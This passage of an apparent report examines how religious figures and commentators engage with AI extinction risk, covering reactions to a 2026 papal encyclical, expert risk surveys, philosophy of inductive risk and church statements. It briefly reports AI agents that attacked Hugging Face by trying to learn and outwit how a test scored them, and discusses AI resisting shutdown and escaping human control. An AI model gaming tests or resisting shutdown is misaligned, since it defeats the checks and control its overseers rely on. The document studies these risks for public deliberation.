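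Mockery from the industry continued on 2 October 2026, when Eliano Younes, an executive at the data company Palantir, answered the pope's remarks about AI-generated art with an edited photograph of the pope in a Palantir hoodie, according to Letters from Leo's *Palantir Executive Mocks Pope Leo XIV as Silicon Valley Splits Over Him*. The newsletter campaigns on the pope's side, but it also reports that Katherine Boyle, a Catholic partner at Andreessen's firm, sided with the Church that week in an argument over machine consciousness. Months earlier, the investor and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had written that the pope was "asking the right questions about AI" (Hoffman, in *Divine Intervention in AI*). Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, welcomed the encyclical's call to share patents, data and infrastructure widely. Mockery therefore does not represent the industry's views well, although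 it spreads more widely than agreement does.

### Religion as a problem for AI companies

Tim Higgins wrote in a Wall Street Journal column of October 2026, also carried by Mint, that "the AI industry's latest challenge is emerging from the pulpit". He described a risk that OpenAI and Anthropic would alienate a large part of the American public, some of whom already disliked data centres and surveillance cameras in their neighbourhoods. *The Pope Takes On AI*, from the technology newsletter Big Technology, had covered the encyclical in a similar way in May, calling the pope "yet another critical voice for the industry to contend with".

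Coverage that treats criticism from clergy as a public relations problem helps investors judge whether churches can hurt a company. But a company has much the same problem whether the accusation is true or false, so this coverage can't show whether the clergy are right or whether they should be speaking at all.

Higgins presents these concerns as a risk to OpenAI, but he takes them more seriously than that framing requires. He writes that those raising them "can't be dismissed as simply Luddites". He also blames the industry for some of its trouble, because its leaders talk about creating a being in their own image that might rebel against them, a story familiar to people who know the Bible. He quotes Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, who thinks AI raises the question of what it means to be human. But because the concerns are framed as a business risk, a reader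 may take them as a description of OpenAI's customers rather than as arguments about AI.

The word "challenge" also describes only part of the relationship. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that companies have sought religious advice on how to teach chatbots right from wrong.

In political coverage, journalists ask which party gains. Lotz wrote that Leo XIV, as the first American pope, was well placed to counter Donald Trump, who had called fears about AI safety a "hoax". A White House official then told her that by "hoax" Trump meant Democrats' use of the fears to score points before the midterm elections. If that is what he meant, he was not answering the engineers, because Democrats could gain votes by warning about a real danger.

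Raw Story's *Billionaire Trump ally melts down in spat with pope* (2026) is cruder. It relays a CNN report that Thiel told the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June that the pope's criticism of AI was inadvertently serving the Chinese Communist Party. The claim raises a real question, since a slowdown in one country could hand the lead to another, but the headline encourages readers to enjoy the quarrel without considering that question.

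### The pulpit as a source of end-times colour

In the same column, Higgins tells readers more about the prophecies that interest one small congregation than about what a national association wants from legislators. He opens with the Baptist pastor Joseph Hutchinson's sermon on Revelation, later mentions that Siri squawked on the pastor's iPhone during the sermon, and ends by saying that Hutchinson is ready for the rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers from the earth. In between, he gives one sentence each to the National Association of Evangelicals' policy statement and the Presbyterian Church's summit, and doesn't say what either body recommended.

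This is good feature writing, and Higgins quotes the pastor fairly. The trouble is that it encourages readers to infer that religious worry about AI comes from belief in the apocalypse, and that anyone who doesn't share that belief can ignore the worry. Hutchinson is a bad example of such worry, because he told Higgins that what he sees coming "doesn't scare me". His reading of Revelation seems to have made him calmer about AI than many engineers are.

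Editors can also make a text sound more apocalyptic than it is. In *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age*, Cusack (2026) compared two treatments of the encyclical. The New York Times found it "disappointingly mild", while Forbes wrote of "moral, social collapse". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, though Cusack chose his examples to make a point and did not survey the coverage.

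Secular writers also draw on scripture. Higgins recalls that after the atomic bombs fell on Japan, the New York Times borrowed from the Old Testament to say that the technology had "sowed the whirlwind". He says AI carries its own whirlwind.

End-times belief is sometimes a necessary part of the story. Patriarch Kirill linked AI to the Book of Revelation in front of a church council, and a reporter who left that out would have misreported him. Focusing on end-times belief misleads the audience when an editor presents one such speaker as representative of all religious speakers.

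### The sensible pope and "science fiction"

Some commentators welcomed Leo XIV because they thought he had not joined in the talk about extinction. The clearest case is *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, a response to the encyclical of May 2026 by Benjamin Jensen, a defence analyst at the American think tank CSIS. Jensen wrote that "by obsessing over science fiction", policymakers were ignoring slow risks that were already doing damage. He praised the pope for recognising that the immediate threat was "not a sentient supercomputer".

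The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* praised the pope for being "uninfected by the apocalyptic doomerism" and for not wasting time on alignment. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) was milder. In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, he complained on 18 June that the public conversation was stuck on competition between laboratories and "abstract debates about the technology's capabilities", and found the pope refreshing by comparison.

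These writers want the pope to be heard, and Jensen wants American politicians to learn from him. But on existential risk the effect can be much the same as exclusion, because they cite him as evidence that the subject is not worth discussing.

The encyclical does not discuss extinction, and Jensen treats that omission as a judgement. This is weak testimony, since a person can leave a danger out because he thinks it unreal, because he thinks others have covered it, or because his advisers could not agree. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) treated the omission as a failure, and said the document sometimes read like a 2022 paper on AI ethics. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) simply listed his warnings about judgement, false intimacy, inequality, democracy and war.

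Jensen's phrase about a sentient supercomputer also misdescribes the argument for existential risk, which does not require a machine that feels anything. His point that legislators have limited time is stronger. If they had neglected biased algorithms and lost jobs because they were focused on extinction, that would be a serious complaint. He mentions billions of dollars and countless congressional hearings, but he gives no example of a measure on bias or jobs that failed for this reason. Even if his complaint and Timnit Gebru's similar one are correct, the danger could still be real.

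A related version of the objection appeared the day after the encyclical in UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026), which is friendlier than its headline suggests. The article uses the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for dire warnings about a technology that really serve to advertise it. The writer thinks of the term whenever an AI executive frets about robot totalitarianism, but presents the pope as someone who has avoided criti-hype.

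In September, on the flight home from France, the pope said he was not in "panic mode", but also that he did not think the experts' concerns were fake news spread for financial or other gain. He may be wrong about the experts' motives, but a commentator who had cited him in May as an authority on what to fear should have been troubled by these remarks, unless the commentator had only ever treated him as an authority because they agreed.

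### Whether fear of AI doom is itself a religion

Another charge is that the case for excluding religious voices would also exclude the scientists who warn about AI. If faith gives nobody standing to speak about extinction, and fear of AI doom is a faith, then these scientists have no more standing than a pastor.

Scholars noticed the likeness between predictions about AI and religious apocalypses long before 2026. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, compared popular books by robotics researchers and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both he found people who were unhappy with the present world and with bodies that decay, and who expected a new world with better bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expected to get there by moving human minds into machines.

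The writers Geraci studied were mostly hopeful, so his book is better evidence about the promise of salvation through AI than about the fear of extinction. Applying it to the fear requires treating doom as the other half of the same story, as damnation is in Revelation. That is plausible for people who believe in both, but less so for an engineer who never expected to live forever and is simply worried about a system she cannot control.

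Most of the more recent examples also concern hope. In Mint's *AI is changing religion and religions are trying to change AI*, Beth Singler, the scholar of digital religion, describes people forming loosely organised new faiths around AI. One group, Theta Noir, awaits a superintelligence called MENA that will give humanity "the great upgrade". Nixon told the New York Times that he had met a generation of scientists who grew up on books such as Richard Dawkins's *The God Delusion*, rejected traditional religion and took up AI as something more real and more powerful. Rayan Krishnan, whose company tests AI models, said people in Silicon Valley talk seriously about building "a machine God".

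Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the Church's belief in the dignity of limited, mortal human beings with Silicon Valley's wish to overcome those limits. As an example of that wish, it quotes Dario Amodei's hope that AI-assisted medicine might let most people alive today live as long as they want.

In June, the Religion News Service podcast Complexified covered the whole range of views on AI, from accelerationists, who want AI sooner, to "doomers". Woodward (2026), in *Building God, Fearing Doom*, introduces the episode by saying that "a theology of sorts" has been building in Silicon Valley. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes the comparison with religion more sharply in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, where he describes the AI companies as both priest and prophet, trying to appease a digital god while warning everyone else of its "impending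 holy wrath". Newport sides with the pope, so he uses the comparison to criticize the companies, not the Church.

Even if all these writers are right about the likeness, they have explained only where the belief came from and why people find it attractive. A belief with religious roots can still be true. Isaac Newton spent years studying the prophecies of Revelation, and nobody rejects his physics for that reason. The newspaper that wrote about the whirlwind in 1945 was describing a real bomb. The argument that a system with a slightly wrong goal might gather resources and resist being switched off has no religious premise, and someone who thinks it mistaken has to find the step that fails.

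Some of the similarity is also unavoidable, because any warning that humanity may end, even one about an asteroid, will resemble Revelation in that respect.

The charge matters more when people rely on experts because they cannot follow the argument themselves. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI threatens extinction, then learns that a well-informed engineer is convinced it does. If nine in ten such engineers would be convinced if the threat were real, and one in ten if it were not, her conviction should raise his estimate to one in two. But perhaps the belief is attractive because it makes her work seem the most important in history and gives her a community that shares it. If eight in ten engineers would hold it even if there were no threat, her conviction should raise his estimate only to one in nine.

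The figures are invented, but they illustrate the charge's effect. If the engineer's belief were proved to be purely a religious craving, his testimony would carry no weight, and the listener would return to his original estimate of one in ten. The proof would not give him a reason to think the danger is unreal. He should apply the same discount to optimists, who may want eternal life or a good return on their shares.

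A second reason to take the charge seriously is that some people who predict an apocalypse count no outcome as evidence against their view. When a preacher's date for the end of the world passes, he says the faithful miscalculated. A forecaster of AI doom could do the same. If a new system misbehaves, she says the danger has begun. If it behaves well, she says it was not yet powerful enough or was hiding its intentions. Any of these answers might be right on a given occasion, but if she would give one of them whatever happened, the behaviour of new systems is no evidence for her view. She can avoid this by saying in advance which results would lower her estimate of the risk, and then lowering it if they occur.

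Hutchinson told Higgins that when people hear more forecasts of doom, they conclude that "the preacher must have been right". They treat warnings about software as support for a reading of Revelation that the forecasters themselves need not accept.

### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, also connects fear of technology with religion, but he argues as a Christian. In private lectures in 2025, he argued that the Antichrist, the deceiver whom some Christians expect before the end of the world, could win power by frightening people with talk of catastrophe and promising safety. On this view, people who want to restrain AI for the sake of human survival may be helping the Antichrist gain power.

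Letters from Leo reports that Thiel named the pope as a possible Antichrist in leaked recordings of the lectures. The Spectator attended a later, invitation-only lecture at Cambridge in January 2026 and gave a more guarded account, which Clarence-Smith relays. In that account, Thiel speculated about candidates for the Antichrist and warned of the danger if the pope aligned himself with a "woke" American president, such as the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Letters from Leo also reports that by 24 September, in Berlin, Thiel was calling Leo a "useful idiot" for the Chinese Communist Party.

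The theology includes a serious political argument, which is that frightened people might give a government powers over technology that it would abuse and never give back. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, made this argument in May without mentioning the Antichrist, when he asked how anyone would stop governments from using such powers "to censor, surveil and control citizens". An atheist can assess this argument. It is a good reason to be careful about how a ban on superintelligence would work, but it has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

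The theological version is harder to assess, and it has the same fault as the prediction that cannot fail. In Thiel's lectures, the Antichrist succeeds by seeming to offer peace and safety, so sounding sensible about the dangers of AI only makes the pope fit the description better, and no moderate statement could count as evidence against the charge.

The lectures do not fit the view that the dispute is between science and faith. A Christian investor accused the pope of helping the devil's side by worrying about AI, while atheists on LessWrong defended the pope.

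### Why people worried about AI might avoid religious allies

A researcher who warns about extinction may not want to share a platform with a bishop, because critics could use a photograph of the two of them, in place of an argument, to suggest that her concern is religious. She may turn down a joint statement she agrees with, or spend half of it explaining that her reasons are scientific.

The LessWrong post on Andreessen shows something like this caution. Mike Solana, a technology industry commentator, had said that hardly any of the pope's online defenders could have gone to Mass the next morning, and that they were playing "status games". The post replies that its author and others supported the pope because he had said something wise and true. "Not because we're Catholics," it adds. An environmental group that agreed with a bishop about a river would probably feel less need to say that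 religion wasn't the reason.

But that post defends the pope at length, and others in the same circles wanted more from him. *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI*, a LessWrong discussion of the encyclical, includes someone who was "very happy" that he took the issues seriously. Transformer complained that he had not engaged with the catastrophic risks that leading scientists describe. The Future of Life Institute has gone furthest, spending money on working with churches, mosques and temples. These examples suggest that many people who worry about AI would rather have the pope's help and put up with the jokes, though the reason to keep a distance is easy to understand.

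They may also be overestimating the damage. Calling a forecast religious embarrasses a computer scientist because she claims to rely on evidence, but it can hardly embarrass a pope. When he tells people to listen to the experts, he is referring them to the experts' evidence rather than to his own authority.

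## Whether science alone can settle how much risk is acceptable

When Leo XIV told people to take the experts' concerns seriously, he left estimating the danger to the experts. If they all told a government minister that a company's next AI system had a two per cent chance of ending humanity, she would still have to decide whether to let the company build it.

How much risk is acceptable depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, what people may give up to avoid it, and who may impose the risk on whom. Evidence can settle some of these questions much better than others, but those who would exclude religious voices from the debate treat AI existential risk as a scientific matter.

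### What evidence can settle

How likely an AI system is to escape control is a question of fact and does not depend on anyone's values. The philosopher Bales (2024) writes in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that judging the chance of an AI takeover requires answering empirical questions, which philosophers are often poorly placed to do. Theologians are surely often poorly placed to answer them too.

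How bad a catastrophe would be is only partly a question of fact. Scientists can study how many people would survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, so a person who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the last survivors. But scientists cannot measure how much worse extinction would be than a disaster with survivors. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between them was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because if everyone died there would be no future generations. Someone who cares only about people alive today would disagree.

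Economists and doctors can estimate the losses from slowing AI, including how many patients would die waiting for a treatment, but their estimates do not settle how many of those deaths are worth accepting to make extinction slightly less likely. Opinion polls show what people prefer, which a minister should know, but a majority can be wrong about what is right. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports a poll that Public First conducted for Politico in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France in mid-September 2026. Between 45 and 51 per cent of people in each country wanted to pause work on more powerful AI, and 31 to 40 per cent wanted it to continue for the sake of the benefits. Nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

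Evidence can also show who would profit from a dangerous system and who would bear the risk, but not whether this is permissible. AI researchers often give their own answers to that question. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March that it was "not acceptable" to deploy dangerous models that could evade human control. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports both remarks, which are partly moral judgements. Training in computer science does not make someone an authority on such judgements, so anyone who thinks a bishop should not comment on what is acceptable has to explain why Bengio may.

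### What the experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among 1,321 researchers. The journal version of the survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the question's wording.

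The group published its latest round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 people who published at leading AI venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. But respondents answered in December 2024, so they could not take account of the attack on Hugging Face or anything else that happened in 2026.

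The researchers' estimates vary widely around the median. The commentator Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them put the risk at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter at 25 per cent or more. He says outsiders can usually trust experts when they agree, but that these experts can't agree on anything. He exaggerates, since about three-quarters of them put the chance at 1 per cent or more. An airline would ground a plane if its engineers disagreed over whether the chance of a crash was 1 or 25 per cent.

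The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has more recent figures for a different outcome, an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. It surveyed a panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates as 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progress is slow. The estimates rise to 1, 5 and 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Two experts who agree about how dangerous such AI would be could therefore give very different forecasts because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

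Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, surveyed in three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if business continued as usual. A loss of more than 100 billion dollars could count as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack that did that much damage would qualify even if nobody died.

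Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who gave the figure of more than 10 per cent in September, was estimating the risk over "the next decade". The bullet points above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", although the article itself quoted him correctly. The data journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also quoted him correctly but then wrote "by 2030". Each change cut about six years off the forecast and made it much more alarming. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk at about 50 per cent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology. Nobody can sensibly average these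 three figures, because they cover different periods and depend on different assumptions.

### Why there is no base rate

An insurer can estimate how likely a house is to burn down from the share of houses that burned last year. This frequency is called a base rate. Nobody can calculate one for superintelligence, because no superintelligence has ever existed. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, but that record is little help in estimating the risk from a machine nobody has built. The record is also weak evidence because people could only ever observe one in which humanity survived.

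Forecasters rely on the argument, set out by Swoboda and colleagues, that a badly chosen goal could lead, step by step, to an AI system that nobody can stop. If a catastrophe requires five steps, a forecaster who gives each step a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets an overall probability of about 8 per cent. Another who gives each step 80 per cent gets about 33 per cent. Engineers can test some of the steps much better than others.

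According to International Business Times, Geoffrey Hinton said in September that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The remarks are consistent if the figure expresses his degree of confidence rather than a measurement. Shendruk complains that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them, and she is right that nobody has measured the risk. But a minister who licenses a system because the figures are unreliable still accepts the risk, whatever it is.

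How a question is worded can change experts' answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that in the 2023 survey, researchers' median forecast differed by more than 69 years depending on whether they were asked about machines that could do people's work or about the full automation of labour. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey asked about extinction. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate her methods.

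Survey results also depend on who responds. An audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent, perhaps because worried people are more likely to attend. AI Impacts contacted a broad group of researchers, but nine in ten did not reply. Portfolio reports that its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies.

Asking language models does not solve the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question. These models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about AI doom, so their answer is not independent evidence.

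### How values enter scientific judgement

Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether scientists can estimate likelihood and leave values to other people. The difficulty is inductive risk, the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that people should demand more certainty that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a value judgement, so scientists make value judgements while doing science.

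He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. An AI company deciding whether a new model is safe enough to train is in a similar position. If it demands too little evidence, it may build something dangerous, and if it demands too much, it may give up a useful, harmless system.

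Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can state how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and the two uses call for different levels of confidence, so a scientist who declared the batch safe would be applying the wrong standard to one of them. On this view, an engineer should tell the minister that a system has, say, a 2 per cent chance of escaping control, and the minister should decide whether that is too high.

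That is good advice, but it works only if the engineer can reach her figure without making the same kind of judgement. Heather Douglas argued in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) that scientists make such judgements much earlier in their research. One of her cases was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides at different times disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting doubtful growths as tumours means fewer missed cancers but more false alarms. A probability based on the slides depends on that choice, even if the scientist who calculates it never mentions values.

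People who study AI face similar choices. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a test scored them and outwit it. One analyst could classify the attack as a fault in a badly isolated test, and another as an early case of AI seeking power. The facts alone do not determine which label to use, and an analyst who especially fears missing a real danger has a reason to choose the more alarming one.

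Douglas also argued, in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), that values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough but must not take the place of evidence. By this standard, a bishop could ask a company for stronger proof that its system is safe, because a mistake could kill everyone, but he could not raise his estimate of the danger merely because he finds the project sinful. The same rule would bar an investor from lowering her estimate because she owns shares in the company.

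When scientists assess AI, they apply values, usually their own. Other people can object to those values only if the scientists state the standards they used.

### The case for public deliberation

The US National Research Council, which advised the federal government, recommended in 1983 that agencies keep the scientific assessment of a risk distinct from decisions about what to do. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), it argued for combining rigorous analysis with deliberation among officials, scientists and people with a stake in the decision. They would meet before the analysis as well as after it, since analysts might otherwise study a question that nobody needed answered.

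Surveys of AI risk differ in what they count as a catastrophe. AI Impacts counts permanent disempowerment along with extinction, while the Forecasting Research Institute counts deaths. If machines ruled everyone forever but killed nobody, only AI Impacts would count it as a catastrophe. A church that considered permanent domination as bad as death could ask for a separate estimate of it, and an atheist legislator might find that estimate just as useful.

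The council's approach would be easier to follow for a waste dump than for AI, because officials can find the people who live next to a dump. Extinction threatens everyone alive, and officials cannot consult future generations. Public consultation may also take years, and AI can change within months.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a government could delay superintelligence by five years. Under a simple rule, the delay is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of extinction, multiplied by the loss from extinction, exceeds the loss from the delay.

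Anna counts only people alive today, so she puts the loss from extinction at 8 billion lives. She thinks the delay would reduce the chance of extinction by half a percentage point, which would save 40 million lives on average (0.005 × 8 billion). But she opposes the delay because she expects 50 million people to die if medical treatments arrive five years later.

Ben accepts all of Anna's forecasts but thinks future people matter too. He adds 24 billion people who might live over the next few centuries, so he puts the potential loss at 32 billion lives. By his count, the same half-point reduction in risk would save an expected 160 million lives, which is why he supports the delay. Better tests of AI could change both their minds but would not settle their disagreement about future people.

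Clara shares Anna's values but thinks engineers could reduce the risk by a full percentage point in the five years. She supports the delay because that reduction is equivalent to saving 80 million lives. Her disagreement with Anna is about facts, and evidence of what engineers could achieve in five years might resolve it.

Anna would support the delay if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.63 percentage points, while Ben would support it for a reduction of only about 0.16 points. As Rudner would expect, their values determine how much evidence each needs.

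| Input | What evidence can show | Where religious training could help |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk from a delay | Tests and forecasts can inform an estimate | Nowhere |
| Deaths in a catastrophe | Biology and medicine can inform an estimate | Nowhere |
| Deaths caused by the delay | Medicine and economics can inform an estimate | Hardly anywhere, though a church that runs hospitals may have useful records |
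| Value of future people | How many there might be | Duties to descendants |
| Weight of a certain death against a possible one | How likely each death is | Duties to the sick and to strangers |
| Need for consent | Whether people do consent | Limits on power over others |

Training in moral philosophy could help with the same inputs as religious training.

Existing surveys don't estimate how much a delay would reduce the risk, which the calculation requires. AI Impacts asked how likely a catastrophe was, not how much a delay would help. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for slow and rapid progress differ by eight percentage points by 2100, but that difference doesn't measure the effect of a five-year delay, because companies might build the same system once the delay ended.

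The experts' disagreement may matter less than Hanania suggests. One of his readers replied that a 2 per cent risk and a 17 per cent risk call for very similar policies. In the example, suppose a delay would halve the risk. Anna would support it at either figure, because it would save an expected 80 million lives at 2 per cent and 680 million at 17 per cent. At 1 per cent it would save only an expected 40 million, and she would oppose it.

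Another of Hanania's readers noted that some forecasters may give low estimates of the risk because they expect governments to restrain AI. A minister who used those estimates to argue against restraint would undermine the expectation they were based on.

Even AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop. Portfolio reports that when researchers were asked in December 2024 which pace of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster progress, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower progress. They may disagree partly because they assign different probabilities to the possible outcomes and partly because they have different values.

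People who object to risking lives without consent would reject the calculation itself, whatever numbers went into it. But patients who died during a delay would not have agreed to the delay either, so both sides can appeal to consent.

### Gould's separation of science and religion

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who was not a believer, argued in "Nonoverlapping Magisteria" (1997) that science and religion have separate areas of authority. Science studies what the universe is made of and why it works as it does, while religion considers ultimate meaning and moral value. Applied to AI, this division would leave engineers to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and let religious bodies discuss what people owe to their descendants.

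But religions also make claims of fact. A pastor who believes in providence, God's care and guidance of the world, might say that God will not let humanity die out. If he is right, there is no risk of extinction for a delay to reduce, and Ben's concern for future people gives Ben no reason to support a delay. The papal claim that AI only imitates intelligence is also at least partly a claim of fact.

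In *Rocks of Ages* (1999), Gould answered that believers should not claim that God intervenes in nature in ways people can know only through revelation. The pastor has no reason to accept this rule if he thinks his belief is true. Richard Dawkins, an atheist, also rejected Gould's separation of science and religion. He argued in *The God Delusion* (2006) that a universe with a God would be very different from one without, and that God's existence is therefore a scientific question.

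Gould was describing how he thought religion ought to behave, and many religions don't behave that way. His separation of science and religion is more useful as a rule for a government's risk assessment. A government minister can leave providence out of her estimate because outsiders cannot check it, without asking the pastor to stop believing in it. The pastor may not need that belief to shape policy. Many people who trust in God's care still wear seat belts, and they could support precautions against AI for the same reason.

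### What follows for the three views

The exclusion view is well supported on the question of how likely an AI catastrophe is. But leaving the whole subject to science and risk analysis does not remove moral judgements from it. For example, an analyst who counts only people alive today gives future people a value of zero, even if she never says so.

Secular ethicists such as Parfit can supply those values. But a supporter of the exclusion view who relies on them concedes that science alone cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. She also needs an argument for consulting philosophers but not theologians.

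The division gives the inclusion view a subject on which religious voices may have something to say, but no evidence that they say it better than anyone else. A bishop could argue that God entrusted the earth to every generation, so the unborn should count as much as the living. The minister could treat this as an argument about the value of future people.

Under the conditional view, the bishop's conclusion about future people is acceptable because he can defend it without mentioning God. The view helps the pastor less, because a forecast restated in secular terms still needs evidence.

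## What religious bodies have said about AI catastrophe, and whether they understand the technology

A bishop who leaves the forecasting to experts still needs to understand what the experts are forecasting. Jeremy Nixon, the AI entrepreneur who dismissed the pope's encyclical, thinks the Church doesn't understand AI at all. Anyone can check his claim by looking at which dangers religious bodies discuss in their publications and whether they describe the technology correctly.

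Religious bodies might discuss extinction, loss of control, or nearer harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. These risks overlap less than people often assume. A system could escape control and do only limited damage, and people could cause extinction with a system that followed their instructions perfectly.

### The Vatican's doctrinal note of January 2025

Two Vatican departments addressed existential risk sixteen months before the encyclical appeared, in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note of 117 paragraphs that Pope Francis approved. The note deals with the risk in paragraph 101, as part of a discussion of war. It begins with weapons that choose their own targets and argues that machines that kill precisely without human help are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. Some AI researchers therefore fear that the technology could threaten whole regions or humanity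 itself, a danger that *Antiqua et Nova* says "demands serious attention".

Paragraph 101 is plainly about extinction, but it leaves out most of the usual argument. An AI system with a badly chosen goal might be dangerous even if no army had given it weapons. Someone who read only this paragraph could conclude that banning autonomous weapons, which the Vatican also wants, would remove the risk.

*Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 102 that the "theoretical risks" of AI deserve attention, but that misuse by malicious people is more immediate and pressing, because AI, like any tool, extends human power. A later section, on people's relationship with God, returns to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a hypothetical form of AI that would match or surpass human intelligence. That section says humanity is ceding control of the world's resources to machines. It then warns against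 idolatry, but doesn't discuss whether people could take that control back, which an engineer would expect to come next.

An international group of scientists and policymakers published the International AI Safety Report in the same week as the Vatican's document. Future of Being Human's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) compared the two and found that both assumed AI is a fundamental change, although the scientists relied on empirical risk assessment and the Vatican on theology. The Vatican's contribution was therefore timely, though it gave extinction only a paragraph.

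### The evangelical letter to Trump

American evangelical leaders were more direct about loss of control. In May 2025 they sent Donald Trump a letter, "Christianity in the Age of AI: An Appeal for Wise Leadership". They wanted AI tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". According to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals dub Trump AI president, call for advisory council*, the letter had about a dozen prominent signatories, including Doug Clay, general superintendent of the Assemblies of God. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* names two, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, both of whom had worked with Trump or spoken at his inauguration.

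That is a good short description of the problem, and it doesn't depend on the machines being conscious or hating anyone. The passages that Perrigo quotes don't mention extinction, although arguments that AI could cause extinction usually involve a machine that outsmarts everyone and obeys nobody. Representatives of the Future of Life Institute shared the letter with journalists, and its wording resembles the institute's distinction between useful tools and a digital god. The signatories may have taken their understanding from the institute, but that wouldn't make their description wrong.

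The signatories' advice is harder to defend. They told Trump that the United States must win the AI race, though not "at any cost". According to Perrigo, Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach AGI first. The winner of that race might be the first to build the kind of machine the signatories reject. If they meant a race to build useful tools, they were encouraging Trump to win a different race from the one he was running. This confusion is about policy rather than technology, and many secular politicians share it.

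### Two statements in October 2025

The religious figures who signed that October's call to prohibit superintelligence took a firmer position. The preamble lists human extinction among the concerns. One signatory was Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI.

The statement is only a few sentences long, so signing it shows that someone, whether a bishop or a politician, agrees with it, but not that they could explain how a system might escape control. But the statement leaves the judgement about safety to scientists, as a bishop without technical training should.

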